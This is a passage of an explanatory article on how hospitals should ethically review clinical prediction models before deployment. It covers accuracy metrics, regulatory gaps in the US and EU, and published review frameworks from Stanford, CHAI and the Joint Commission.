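# Ethical review of clinical prediction models before deployment: what it should cover and who should lead it

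## What a clinical prediction model is and what an ethical review adds

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the risk of a health outcome. The outcome may be a future event, such as a heart attack within ten years, or an undetected illness the patient already has. Hospitals use these estimates to decide which patients to call, test or watch more closely. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI connected to their electronic records in 2024. That category also includes billing and scheduling tools.

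An ethical review systematically examines, before a model is used in care, whom the model may help, harm or wrong and what the hospital should do about it. Reviewers can do this without being able to build a model, but they need to understand the steps from a patient's record to what happens to the patient, because the choices they have to judge are made in those steps.

### From a patient's record to a flag

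Developers fit a clinical prediction model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The hospital then runs it on current patients to give each one a risk score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, write the score as a conditional probability, Pr(Y = 1 | X), which is the chance that the outcome Y occurs given the information X about the patient. One of their examples is EuroSCORE II, which uses a patient's age, gender and existing conditions to estimate the chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery.

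A risk score affects patients only once someone decides how to use it. The hospital sets a threshold, the score above which it flags a patient for action. A nurse then phones the patient, a doctor orders a test, and the patient either attends or doesn't. This chain of people and actions is the model's workflow.

This section and later ones use an invented example. A model screens the records of 10,000 clinic patients, 600 of whom have an artery disease without knowing it. It flags 1,310 patients, of whom 460 have the disease and 850 do not, and it misses the other 140 who have it. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar real case at Stanford Health Care, where a risk score for peripheral arterial disease selects patients for referral to a vascular clinic, but none of the numbers in the example come from Stanford.

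| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 460 | 850 | 1,310 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 8,550 | 8,690 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, is 460 of 600, or 76.7%. The false positive rate, the share of patients without the condition whom the model flags, is 850 of 9,400, or 9.0%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 460 of 1,310, or 35.1%.

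People confuse these figures easily, because each divides by a different group. A false positive rate of 9% sounds low. Yet almost two in three of the patients who get a call do not have the disease, simply because patients without it outnumber patients with it by nearly sixteen to one. Prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition, enters the calculation directly:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

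Suppose a second clinic runs the same model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, but only 300 of its 10,000 patients have the disease. The model flags 230 of them correctly and about 877 other patients wrongly, so the positive predictive value drops to about 21%. A hospital can therefore learn little from a vendor's positive predictive value at another site about how many of its own flagged patients will have the disease.

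Calibration is how closely a model's predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 20% each, about 40 of them should have the disease. If only 20 do, the model overstates their risk twofold, though it may still rank patients in the right order. A clinic that uses only the ranking may not notice the error, but a doctor who tells one of these patients that their risk is one in five misinforms them.

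Choosing the threshold requires a value judgment. If the clinic lowers it, the model will find some of the 140 patients it now misses, but it will also flag more of the 8,550 it now does not flag. The accuracy figures cannot determine how many unnecessary tests one earlier diagnosis is worth, and the patients who benefit from a lower threshold are not the ones who undergo those tests.

In practice, the same threshold can also perform differently from one hospital to another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the second version of a model from the records company Epic Systems that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. Across 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, the threshold needed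 to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, even though each site had tuned the model to its own past patients. Positive predictive value at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%. The model separated septic from non-septic patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, but a flag there was correct less often than at Oregon Health & Science University (20% versus 26%), where sepsis was more than three times as common among the patients analyzed.

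### Why the workflow belongs in the review

The same drug can cure, do nothing or poison, depending on the dose, the schedule and the patient, so it can't be judged by its molecule alone. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to prediction models. They call the model plus everything needed to use it well an "intervention ensemble", and they want reviewers to examine six parts of it: the purpose, the model's task and how its output enters decisions, the performance thresholds, the results in different patient groups, the conditions and limits of use, and the monitoring plan.

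Their evidence that accuracy alone is not enough comes partly from cancer screening. Computer-aided detection reliably finds abnormalities, but many are benign, and finding them can lead to anxiety, low-value tests and expense without improving anyone's health. They also cite systematic reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did no better than standard care. The rest did better, at least on the outcome each trial measured, so the reviews support only the limited conclusion that good accuracy makes benefit possible but does not prove it.

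In the artery example, the 76.7% is an upper limit on benefit. The model correctly flags 460 patients, but they can benefit only if staff reach them, they come in for a test, and they then get a treatment they would otherwise have missed. Callahan and colleagues make the general point that a model's benefit depends on the interplay of its output, the rule for acting on it, the capacity of staff to act, and the benefits and harms of the action. In one of their cases, a team at Stanford proposed a model to help cancer patients avoid unplanned emergency visits, with full-time nurses to contact the patients it flagged. The assessors found the staffing cost unsustainable for the roughly 700 patients a year whom the plan would affect, but noted that including other types of cancer could change the result.

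A model's success can depend on work that the proposal barely mentions and that a reviewer who looked only at the algorithm would miss. McCradden and colleagues point to Madeleine Clare Elish's study of Sepsis Watch, another sepsis model. The model's efficacy relied heavily on nurses who pressed the care teams to pay attention to its output.

A more technical reason to consider the model and workflow together is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome the model was built to predict, an effect statisticians call performative prediction. For example, a doctor sees a high score on QRISK3, a British model of ten-year cardiovascular risk, and prescribes a statin, and the patient avoids a heart attack. If developers later retrain the model on that patient's record, which shows no heart attack, it will underestimate the risk for similar patients, who may then go without the statin. Chislett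 and colleagues expect most clinical prediction models to have this effect to some degree, since they are used to change outcomes. A model's accuracy therefore depends partly on the care around it, and the figures a hospital approves on the first day may not hold once staff act on the predictions.

### How ethical review differs from four other checks

A hospital may already put a model through technical validation, regulatory clearance, research ethics review, and privacy or security review. Each can be done well without addressing the main ethical questions.

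In technical validation, analysts compare a model's scores with what happened to patients. They may use old records or a silent trial, in which the model runs on live data but clinicians do not see its output. Ethical reviewers depend on this work and cannot assume it has been done. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the first version of Epic's sepsis model before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Doctors and nurses had not recognized the problem because they saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not see how the model performed overall.

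The ethics assessors at Stanford had questions about two other models that good validation results would not have answered. One model picks out emergency patients who may be having a particular kind of heart attack and need an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The assessors wanted to know whether other patients would lose access to an electrocardiogram if the model found more of these patients while the department performed about the same number of recordings. The other model estimates the calcium in patients' coronary arteries from CT scans, and the assessors wanted to know who is responsible for a patient once that estimate exists.

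Regulatory clearance covers less than many people assume. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, including some software. Under a federal statute, decision-support software for clinicians falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document:

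1. The software does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as the contents of a patient's record.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

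Many risk scores may not meet the third criterion because they give one specific answer. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that produced a risk score for a specific disease failed the criterion. The agency deleted that statement in January 2026 without seeking public comment, as Gonzalez and Newberger explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), a legal commentary. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a model that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A model that predicts such events in the next 24 hours remains a device under active oversight, as do sepsis alarms and alerts that a patient is deteriorating.

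Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA has not made clear which time frame between those two examples would require its review. They accept that the agency was often too strict with low-risk software, but also see some risk to patients from scores that nobody has properly validated. The invented artery model is one of the unclear cases. It uses ordinary records and leaves a doctor time to think, which favors leniency, but it is meant to detect a disease already present, and none of the FDA's examples settles that case. Its developer could plausibly conclude that no clearance is needed, and the clinic would then be the first to examine it outside the developer's team.

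When regulators do clear a model, they assess the product in general. The FDA approved IDx-DR, which screens images of the eye for damage from diabetes, after a large observational trial that set minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom a test correctly leaves unflagged). McCradden and colleagues note that the trial did not test whether patients had better outcomes. Regulators also cannot know whether a particular clinic has enough eye specialists to see the people the software refers.

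Research ethics review leaves a different gap. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in research, examines studies meant to produce generalizable knowledge. A hospital that starts using a purchased model to improve its own care usually regards this as operations or quality improvement, so the board may never review it. In the study of Epic's second sepsis model, for example, the review board at every site approved the research, and the requirement for patients' consent was waived because analyzing existing data carried minimal risk. By then the model was already triggering alerts about those same patients, but the boards' approval covered only the study of their records.

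Because of this line, using a model on every patient can attract less ethical scrutiny than leaving some patients out to learn from them. In the United Kingdom, Chislett and colleagues write, a doctor may use a prediction model in a patient's care without asking for the patient's consent. But consent may become ethically necessary if a health service withholds some patients' scores to collect retraining data that the model has not influenced, even though those patients receive the same care everyone received before the model arrived.

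Privacy and security reviewers ask whether the hospital may lawfully use the data, who can see them, where they go and how well the system resists intrusion. This partly overlaps with ethical review, since Stanford's assessors also ask whether sharing patient information with a developer could harm patients' interests. But even if the clinic ran the artery model entirely on its own servers and disclosed no patient information, the model could still give 850 people without the disease reason to worry about their arteries.

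## Deciding which models to review, when, and on which questions

A hospital cannot give every prediction model a full ethical review. It needs a quick way to sort proposals, and it has to bring reviewers in while they can still change something. It also has to choose which questions to ask, because the published lists together contain hundreds.

To decide which models to review, a hospital needs to know which ones it has. Some come from vendors, some from the hospital's own researchers, and others arrive inside software the hospital already owns. At Stanford, every AI system proposed for deployment must go through a Fair, Useful and Reliable AI Models (FURM) assessment. Callahan and colleagues note that this helps the health system keep track of its projects and answer outside enquiries, such as one from California's attorney general in 2023. Few hospitals have the staff to assess every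 system. In *Organizational Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Kim, Boag and colleagues (2023) describe all but the largest research and teaching systems as ill equipped to evaluate AI products from outside.

### Sorting by risk, reach and autonomy

The most important facts about a proposal at this stage are how badly a wrong output could hurt a patient, how many patients the model will affect, and how much is done in response to its output before anyone exercises judgment.

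Under the *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024), a draft for hospitals and developers, a licensed clinician rates a model's clinical risk on a grid where Level IV is the highest. The checklist comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that works with health systems, technology companies and patient advocates. CHAI borrowed the grid from an international forum of medical device regulators.

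| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | II | I | I |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Critical | IV | III | II |

The invented artery model would probably be level II because the disease is serious and a flag leads to a test rather than a diagnosis. A sepsis alarm would be level III because sepsis is critical.

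The columns also give a rough measure of autonomy, which reviewers should judge from the workflow rather than the vendor's description. If clerks book a scan for every flagged patient, the score is driving care, even if the vendor says it only informs doctors. In its pre-pilot checklist, CHAI (2024) also asks whether a designated person can contest or override the output. Reviewers should also ask whether that person has the time and information to do so, because a nurse who has to clear a long list of flags before noon cannot override them in practice.

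The grid does not account for how many patients a model affects. A level I model that decides who gets a reminder call may affect every patient at a hospital, while a level IV model may run only a few times a year. CHAI therefore adds a form on population impact. Reviewers rate eight kinds of effect on patients, including access to services, emotional well-being, cost and trust, by degree, direction and scale. A model that mainly affects one vulnerable group gets the same scale rating as one that affects a substantial proportion of all patients. Reviewers also list people whom the model might affect unexpectedly, such as patients who do not speak English or those at a newly acquired hospital with a different records system.

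It is safer for a hospital to send a model to full review when any one of these three ratings is high than to combine them into one score. In a combined score, a low rating for clinical risk could offset a high rating for the number of patients. The artery model qualifies for full review on the number of patients alone, since it screens 10,000 people and leads to 1,310 phone calls.

A short screening form can do the first sort with less expertise. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025) has 27 questions in five groups, and the project team can answer them itself. Its drafters present it as an early screen and not a full review. They give two stopping rules:

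- If the team answers "No" or "Unclear" to more than two questions in any group, it should pause and contact the hospital's ethics consultation service.
- If the team answers "No" to any of ten starred questions, it should pause immediately and seek a consultation. The starred questions include whether a human can override the tool, whether patients can opt out, whether someone is accountable for the outputs, and whether there is a plan to assess safety and efficacy where the tool will be used.

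The artery team would probably stop at the third question, because the model reads records in the background and the answer is "No" unless the clinic has set up a way for patients to opt out. Most models that screen records would stop there too, so the form may send nearly all of them to a consultation. That is cautious, but it does not help an ethics service decide which models to take first.

The rules also give the wrong result when "No" is the reassuring answer. One starred question asks whether the AI uses sensitive attributes such as race, gender or language to make predictions. Taken literally, the rules let a team continue if its model uses race but require an immediate pause if it uses no sensitive attributes. Three questions in the safety group have the same problem. They ask whether the tool gives patients medical advice, predicts stigmatized conditions such as substance abuse,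 or targets vulnerable people. Three "No" answers are enough to require a pause, even though they mean the tool does none of these things. The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, and an ethicist reading the form would recognize the mistake. A hospital that adopts the form should still reword these questions so that "No" always indicates a concern, especially if software will count the answers.

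### What reviewers can still change at each point

Stanford's assessment has three stages. In the first, "What and Why", the assessors define the problem, simulate how useful the model would be with the staff available, project its finances and examine its ethics. At this stage the model may be only a description of a task. The second stage, "How", covers the technical work of testing and installing the model, and in the third, "Impact", the assessors plan how to monitor and evaluate it in use. Besides sorting proposals by risk, Stanford moves them to the later stages only if their potential impact and value justify it.

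CHAI sets four checkpoints in a similar sequence: during planning, before a small pilot, before full deployment, and at intervals while the model is in use.

Reviewers have the most freedom before the hospital buys or builds a model. They can ask whether a simple rule would do as well. They can object to the outcome the model predicts, for example if the developer has used patients' past costs as a stand-in for their need for care. They can also influence the contract, and the hospital has much less leverage once it has signed. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, and the coalition CHAI published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises buyers to ask how the vendor tested the tool and evaluated bias, and whether the vendor will tune or validate it on patients like the hospital's own. It also advises them to agree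 with the vendor during contracting on who will monitor the tool. CHAI's planning checklist has further questions for vendors, such as whether they would let a third party evaluate bias and whether they can assure the hospital that nobody will use its patients' data to predict unrelated sensitive information.

Reviewers lack local evidence at the time of purchase, so any estimate of benefit rests on figures from elsewhere. Wong and colleagues found that, for Epic's sepsis model, the threshold needed to catch the same share of cases can differ more than twofold between health systems.

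A silent trial supplies the local figures. Just before it starts, reviewers can still choose which patient groups to compare, which thresholds to try and which outcome counts as a correct flag. If the trial team does not record patients' language or insurance status, nobody can later use the trial to check whether the model performs worse for some of those groups. The team can also check whether the model's inputs are available when it needs them. CHAI gives the example of a model trained on past records that relies on diagnosis codes, which may not be available until after a hospital stay has ended. Reviewers should also settle in advance what the trial team will do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger and the doctors appear not to have noticed.

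CHAI has no checkpoint at this stage. Its planning review comes before the design work, and its next review comes after the silent evaluation, when adding a group or an outcome would require repeating the trial.

Before live use, reviewers have the trial results and can still change nearly everything around the model: the threshold, the number of staff and their training, the clinics that will use it, what patients are told and the plan for withdrawing it. They can seldom change what the model predicts. They can refuse the model, but this is harder by then because the hospital has paid for it and a clinical team is waiting.

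CHAI splits this last step into a limited pilot and then full deployment. In its end-of-pilot checklist, CHAI (2024) asks whether the pilot site represented everyone the model will eventually affect and whether the team has documented every unintended negative outcome. A pilot gives evidence that a silent trial cannot, because staff act on the output. It also exposes patients to the model, so it needs ethical review before it begins.

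A hospital with time for only one thorough review should hold it before signing the contract, and should make the purchase conditional on a silent trial with limits agreed in advance. Someone must then compare the results with those limits, which takes much less work than a second full review. For models already in use, Stanford's team can carry out just the later stages, to change how staff use them or to plan a proper evaluation.

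### What the published lists cover

More than 200 sets of AI guidelines exist worldwide, and most are too abstract to help with everyday work, according to CHAI's *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024). Stanford's list is one of the more practical. Its ethics assessors explore seven principles in interviews, with questions such as these:

- Responsibility: who answers for the model's performance once it is in use?
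- Equity: might it work better for some patient groups, or raise some patients' costs?
- Traceability: can others inspect and audit its methods?
- Reliability: has anyone tested its safety in a similar setting?
- Governance: can people detect harm and switch the model off?
- Nonmaleficence: what evidence is there that patients will do better, and are the assumptions about how clinicians will respond realistic?
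- Autonomy: does the model help or hinder patients' own decisions, and what, if anything, should they be told?

CHAI sorts its much longer checklists under usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security. The Joint Commission guidance is more about the organization than the individual model. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The World Health Organization's (WHO) six principles for AI in health are to protect human autonomy, promote well-being and safety, make systems transparent and explainable, hold someone responsible and accountable for them, include people equitably, and keep the technology responsive and sustainable.

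For the Health AI Partnership, a group of US health systems and other organizations, Kim and colleagues interviewed 89 professionals about how institutions adopt AI. They identified eight decision points, starting with how a hospital identifies a problem and decides that it deserves priority. These have the advantage of following the order in which managers make decisions. However, of the 70 interviewees from partner organizations, 53 had technical or operational roles and 12 had clinical ones, so the decision points are a better guide to how institutions work than to what patients would want them to ask. The table below omits them because they are a sequence of decisions, not a list of topics.

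| Topic | Stanford (FURM) | CHAI checklists | Joint Commission and CHAI | WHO principles, by title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consent or disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure, consent and opting out | Disclosure "when appropriate", consent when relevant | Only through autonomy and transparency |
| Deskilling | No | Not in the planning or full-deployment criteria; over-reliance instead | No; over-reliance instead | No |
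| Patient burden | In part: costs to patients | In part: waiting, effort, emotional effects, cost | No | Only through well-being |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes, as harm from sharing data with the developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cost to the hospital | Yes, in a separate financial projection | Yes | No | No |

Deskilling is the clearest gap. CHAI and the Joint Commission cover over-reliance, in which a doctor wrongly follows the model. Deskilling is a decline in what the doctor can do without the model after, say, a year of using it, and training people to question the output does not necessarily prevent it. Patient burden is also thinly covered. CHAI's population-impact form includes waiting time and the effort of arranging care, but not the tests that follow a false flag, which 850 people would face in the artery example. Rochester's screening form has no questions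 about deskilling or patient burden.

Research on hospital AI is similarly uneven. Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, searched the literature up to December 2023 and found 673 publications on AI in hospitals that mentioned at least one WHO principle. They counted how many discussed each principle in depth, with extended reasoning, examples or a place in the study's methods. The share was 49% for equity, 45% for transparency, 42% for autonomy, 29% for responsibility, 26% for well-being and safety, and 6% for responsiveness and sustainability.

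These percentages overstate how much attention the field pays to ethics, because the reviewers left out papers that mentioned none of the principles. Many of the included papers were reviews or opinion pieces. Only 44 developed a specific clinical application, and among those the figures fell to 11% for well-being and safety and 7% for responsibility. None of these applications had reached clinical use. A hospital will find very few examples in this literature of how others handled accountability for a working model, even though every list in the table includes accountability.

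### A criterion for what belongs before deployment

CHAI chose its criteria largely by survey. It kept those that at least half of the respondents rated extremely important, and added some after further discussion. Importance alone is a poor filter for a review before deployment, because an important question may have no answer yet, or may have an answer that would change nothing. A stricter approach is to include a question only if it meets three conditions:

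1. The answer could change the decision, by leading the hospital to refuse the model, delay it, or alter its design or workflow.
2. Reviewers can know or estimate the answer before the model goes live.
3. The harm would be hard to undo if they left the question until later.

The question of whether the clinic has enough appointments for 1,310 flagged patients easily meets all three criteria. If there are too few, the clinic can raise the threshold or hire staff. A simulation can give a reasonable estimate of whether there will be enough. A patient whose disease worsens in the queue cannot get the lost months back. The layout of the message on a doctor's screen can usually wait for the pilot. It affects the design, and test users can comment on it in advance, but the clinic can correct a clumsy layout within days.

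The condition has to cover wrongs as well as harms, because patients can have a fair complaint even if they were not injured. Suppose the clinic starts using the model without telling patients, then decides six months later to tell them. It can inform everyone from then on, but it cannot give the patients it has already called the chance to know beforehand.

Deskilling is a harder case because it fails the test of being knowable in advance. Before the artery model goes live, nobody can say how well the clinic's doctors will recognize the disease without it two years later. But lost skill may be slow to rebuild, and dropping the question would repeat the omission in the published lists. It makes sense to amend the test so that when a serious harm is hard to reverse and impossible to estimate, a plan for detecting it must be in place before deployment. To find out later whether its doctors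 have lost skill, the clinic must measure that skill before they start using the model.

A proposer team could also abuse this criterion by collecting no data on an awkward fairness question and then declaring the answer unknowable. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the team could reasonably get the answer before going live, for instance through a silent trial, rather than whether it already has the answer.

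Only monitoring after deployment can show whether accuracy declines as patients and treatments change, how often staff override the model, whether patients in each group do better, and what unintended uses people find for it. Before deployment, reviewers need to know who will collect these results, what result would stop the model's use, and who has the authority to switch it off, because a harm that looks reversible may otherwise continue for years. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to check tools that inform or drive clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to arrange for vendors to tell them about updates that might call for an unplanned check.

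A shorter list also helps with the objection that long ones turn into box-ticking. CHAI's checklists contain more than 300 criteria before full deployment, and many concern whether a plan, document or process exists. A team can truthfully answer yes to these and learn nothing about its model. In CHAI's own worked example, one criterion is whether the hospital will systematically compare outcomes across social groups. The sample answer reports that the team has done so and found that emergency admissions fell overall, but that Black patients had more of them after discharge than the majority group at the same threshold. This would count as a yes on a yes-or-no form, but the sample reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why.

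CHAI says its checklist is not a pass-fail test, and it asks one person to gather the evidence and another to judge it. Both are good protections, but they take staff time. HIT Consultant, a trade publication, reports that complex frameworks were often unworkable for regional and safety-net hospitals, and that CHAI later had more than 150 people from over 100 care organizations help write simpler playbooks.

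It is also unclear whether publishing principles changes what people examine. Ihaddouchen and colleagues found that papers discussed an average of 2.0 WHO principles in depth both before and after WHO issued its guidance in 2021. The period afterwards was short, and journal articles are not hospital reviews, but the result does not support the idea that a new list by itself leads people to examine more principles.

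Long lists are still useful as a final check for anything the reviewers forgot. For the review itself, they can use just the questions that meet the criterion, perhaps ten or fifteen. Before seeing the evidence, they can write beside each question which answer would lead them to refuse or alter the model, which makes it harder to just tick boxes.

### What the law requires before use

US law regulates parts of this process but does not require an ethical review. The FDA's device rules apply mainly to manufacturers. Hospitals must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, whenever they use identifiable patient information for a model. The Joint Commission and CHAI explain that this means having a suitable contract with any vendor that handles the information and sharing no more of it than necessary. Federal anti-discrimination law also applies to patient care. The Joint Commission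 guidance is voluntary, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, and the certification program that the Joint Commission plans to build on it will be too.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for "deployers", meaning organizations that use an AI system, and these include hospitals. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems and do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, was a response to delays in the technical standards and national oversight bodies that the original timetable relied on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

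- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk in its Annex III. Emergency patient triage is one of them.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI covered by existing product-safety law, which includes medical devices.

Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include models in publicly run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

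Most clinical prediction models will probably fall under the 2028 date. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, and that this is true of the vast majority of AI devices, including decision-support software. The artery model, which might need no clearance in the United States, would probably be high-risk in Europe. The date could still become less important, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising device law so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

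Once the duties apply, Article 26 of the Act will require hospitals to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system and keep its logs. Article 27 comes closest to an ethical review. Before first use, public bodies and private organizations that provide public services must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. They must describe who is likely to be affected, how those people might be harmed, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs. But Article 27 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public hospital would therefore have to make this assessment for an emergency triage model but not for the artery model.

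Some European duties already apply. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before large-scale processing of health data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The amended AI Act also requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is a weaker duty than the original requirement to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The amendment gives hospitals a new legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in a model, where this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place. Orrick notes that this provision does not oblige them to look for bias.

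## Gathering the facts and the views of those affected

To answer the questions they have chosen, reviewers need to read documents about the model and talk with the people it will affect. The documents should come first, because a nurse or patient can't give a specific opinion of a tool that has been described only vaguely.

### The facts to establish first

The statement of intended use should name the patients, the point in their care and the decision that the score supports. It should also be narrow enough to rule out other uses. If the artery model's stated use is "identifying patients at risk", it would be hard to object if an insurer asked for the scores. A narrower statement, such as "choosing which patients of this clinic to phone and offer a test", would exclude the insurer's use.

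Reviewers then need to know whose records the developer used to train the model, which hospitals and years the records came from, and how the developer decided which patients had the disease. If the artery model's developer relied on recorded diagnoses, patients whose doctors never tested them would count as healthy, and the model would learn to miss people like them.

Local test results should include counts as well as percentages. A reviewer can use the four counts in the artery table (460, 850, 140 and 8,550) to work out the sensitivity, the false positive rate and the number of phone calls, none of which can be calculated from a single accuracy figure from the vendor.

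A workflow diagram should show every step from the patient's record to treatment, with a job title beside each. A step with no job title is often the most useful discovery. Char's *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI* describes a gap of this kind at Stanford. Researchers there had a grant to develop AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but Stanford Health Care had no response team for these clots, so no clinical service was responsible for improving their care. Interviews suggested that AI had no clear use or immediate value there, and a more accurate model would not have changed that.

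*The PALLI-AI Framework*, a 2026 checklist for AI in palliative care, gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in hospital and triggers palliative referrals. Its developers may report the patient population, the calibration and the effect on referrals, but still leave open whether a high risk of death is a good stand-in for needing palliative care, who acts on the alert, and who is responsible for a false one.

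### What vendors must disclose

The vendor of a purchased model holds many of these facts. A US rule requires many vendors to share them, but it ends on 28 December 2026.

The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification program for electronic records software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, a company that offers a predictive tool in its certified software has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

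HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of the attributes, which vendors must describe in plain language. They include the developer, the funder, the intended use, out-of-scope uses, the training and test data, and any use of demographic information. Identifying the funder can reveal a conflict of interest. For example, Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approval for treatments in which vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denied requests.

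The rule never covered everything a reviewer needs. It applied only to tools that health records companies chose to include in their certified software, so it did not cover models written by a hospital's own researchers. Reviewers also could not get local test results or a description of the workflow from it.

ONC removed the requirement in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which it published on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect two months later (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Certification also no longer requires vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools, which had included monitoring for declines in performance (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC had proposed cutting 34 of its 60 certification criteria and finally cut 14, but it still removed the model information requirement as proposed.

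According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety fell under the FDA and the federal anti-discrimination rule. Less than two years earlier, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) had urged clinicians to tell their leaders and vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

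The first reason is probably true, since a doctor with a waiting patient has little use for a description of training data. But a large majority of public commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. Low use at the bedside is weak evidence about how useful the information was to those staff. The third reason does not cover the many decision-support tools that fall outside FDA review.

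Hospitals can still get the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every update. For tools already in use, a hospital should save copies of the existing attributes before the vendor can take them down. Vendors that complied with the rule have already prepared this information, so a reviewer should ask for a good explanation if such a vendor refuses to share it.

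### What clinicians want on a label

For *Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* (2022), a team based mainly at the University of Michigan interviewed 46 clinicians, administrators, developers, IT staff and project managers at a large academic medical center. The team showed them a draft information label, similar to a food label, and revised it over the course of the interviews. The label described a hypothetical model that predicts which patients with hepatitis C will become seriously ill, so that a hospital can decide who gets costly treatment first.

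The interviewees needed four kinds of information:

- who developed the model and who else uses it
- how the developers built it, including the data and the original purpose
- whether other experts have reviewed it and when anyone last updated it
- which patient populations someone has validated it on.

Clinicians particularly wanted to know whether the model had worked on their own patients or very similar ones. Most non-developers said they lacked the time and knowledge to judge the statistical methods, so they looked for the name of an institution they trusted.

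Trusting a model because other hospitals use it is understandable but risky. A list of the hospitals using Epic's first sepsis model would have reassured a doctor even though the model performed poorly. A reviewer should ask what the other hospitals measured, and disregard any that measured nothing.

Bias and equity came up in these interviews but were not among the main priorities. The researchers therefore interviewed ten more people with expertise in prediction models, clinical care and health equity, who added two items: what the hospital will use the model for, and how the model relates to existing inequalities. A hospital could use the same hepatitis C score to help sicker patients get treatment or to avoid expensive patients, and a description of the algorithm would not show which.

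The study took place at one institution that had experience building models, and it did not test whether a label improves decisions. It also did not include patients, whose views the researchers recommended seeking next.

### How Stanford's ethics assessors gather views

The Stanford Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI) carries out the ethics part of Stanford's FURM assessments. Its directors are Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anesthesiologist and bioethics researcher. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, a small team without much technical knowledge of machine learning should be able to finish an assessment within 30 days. It has six steps:

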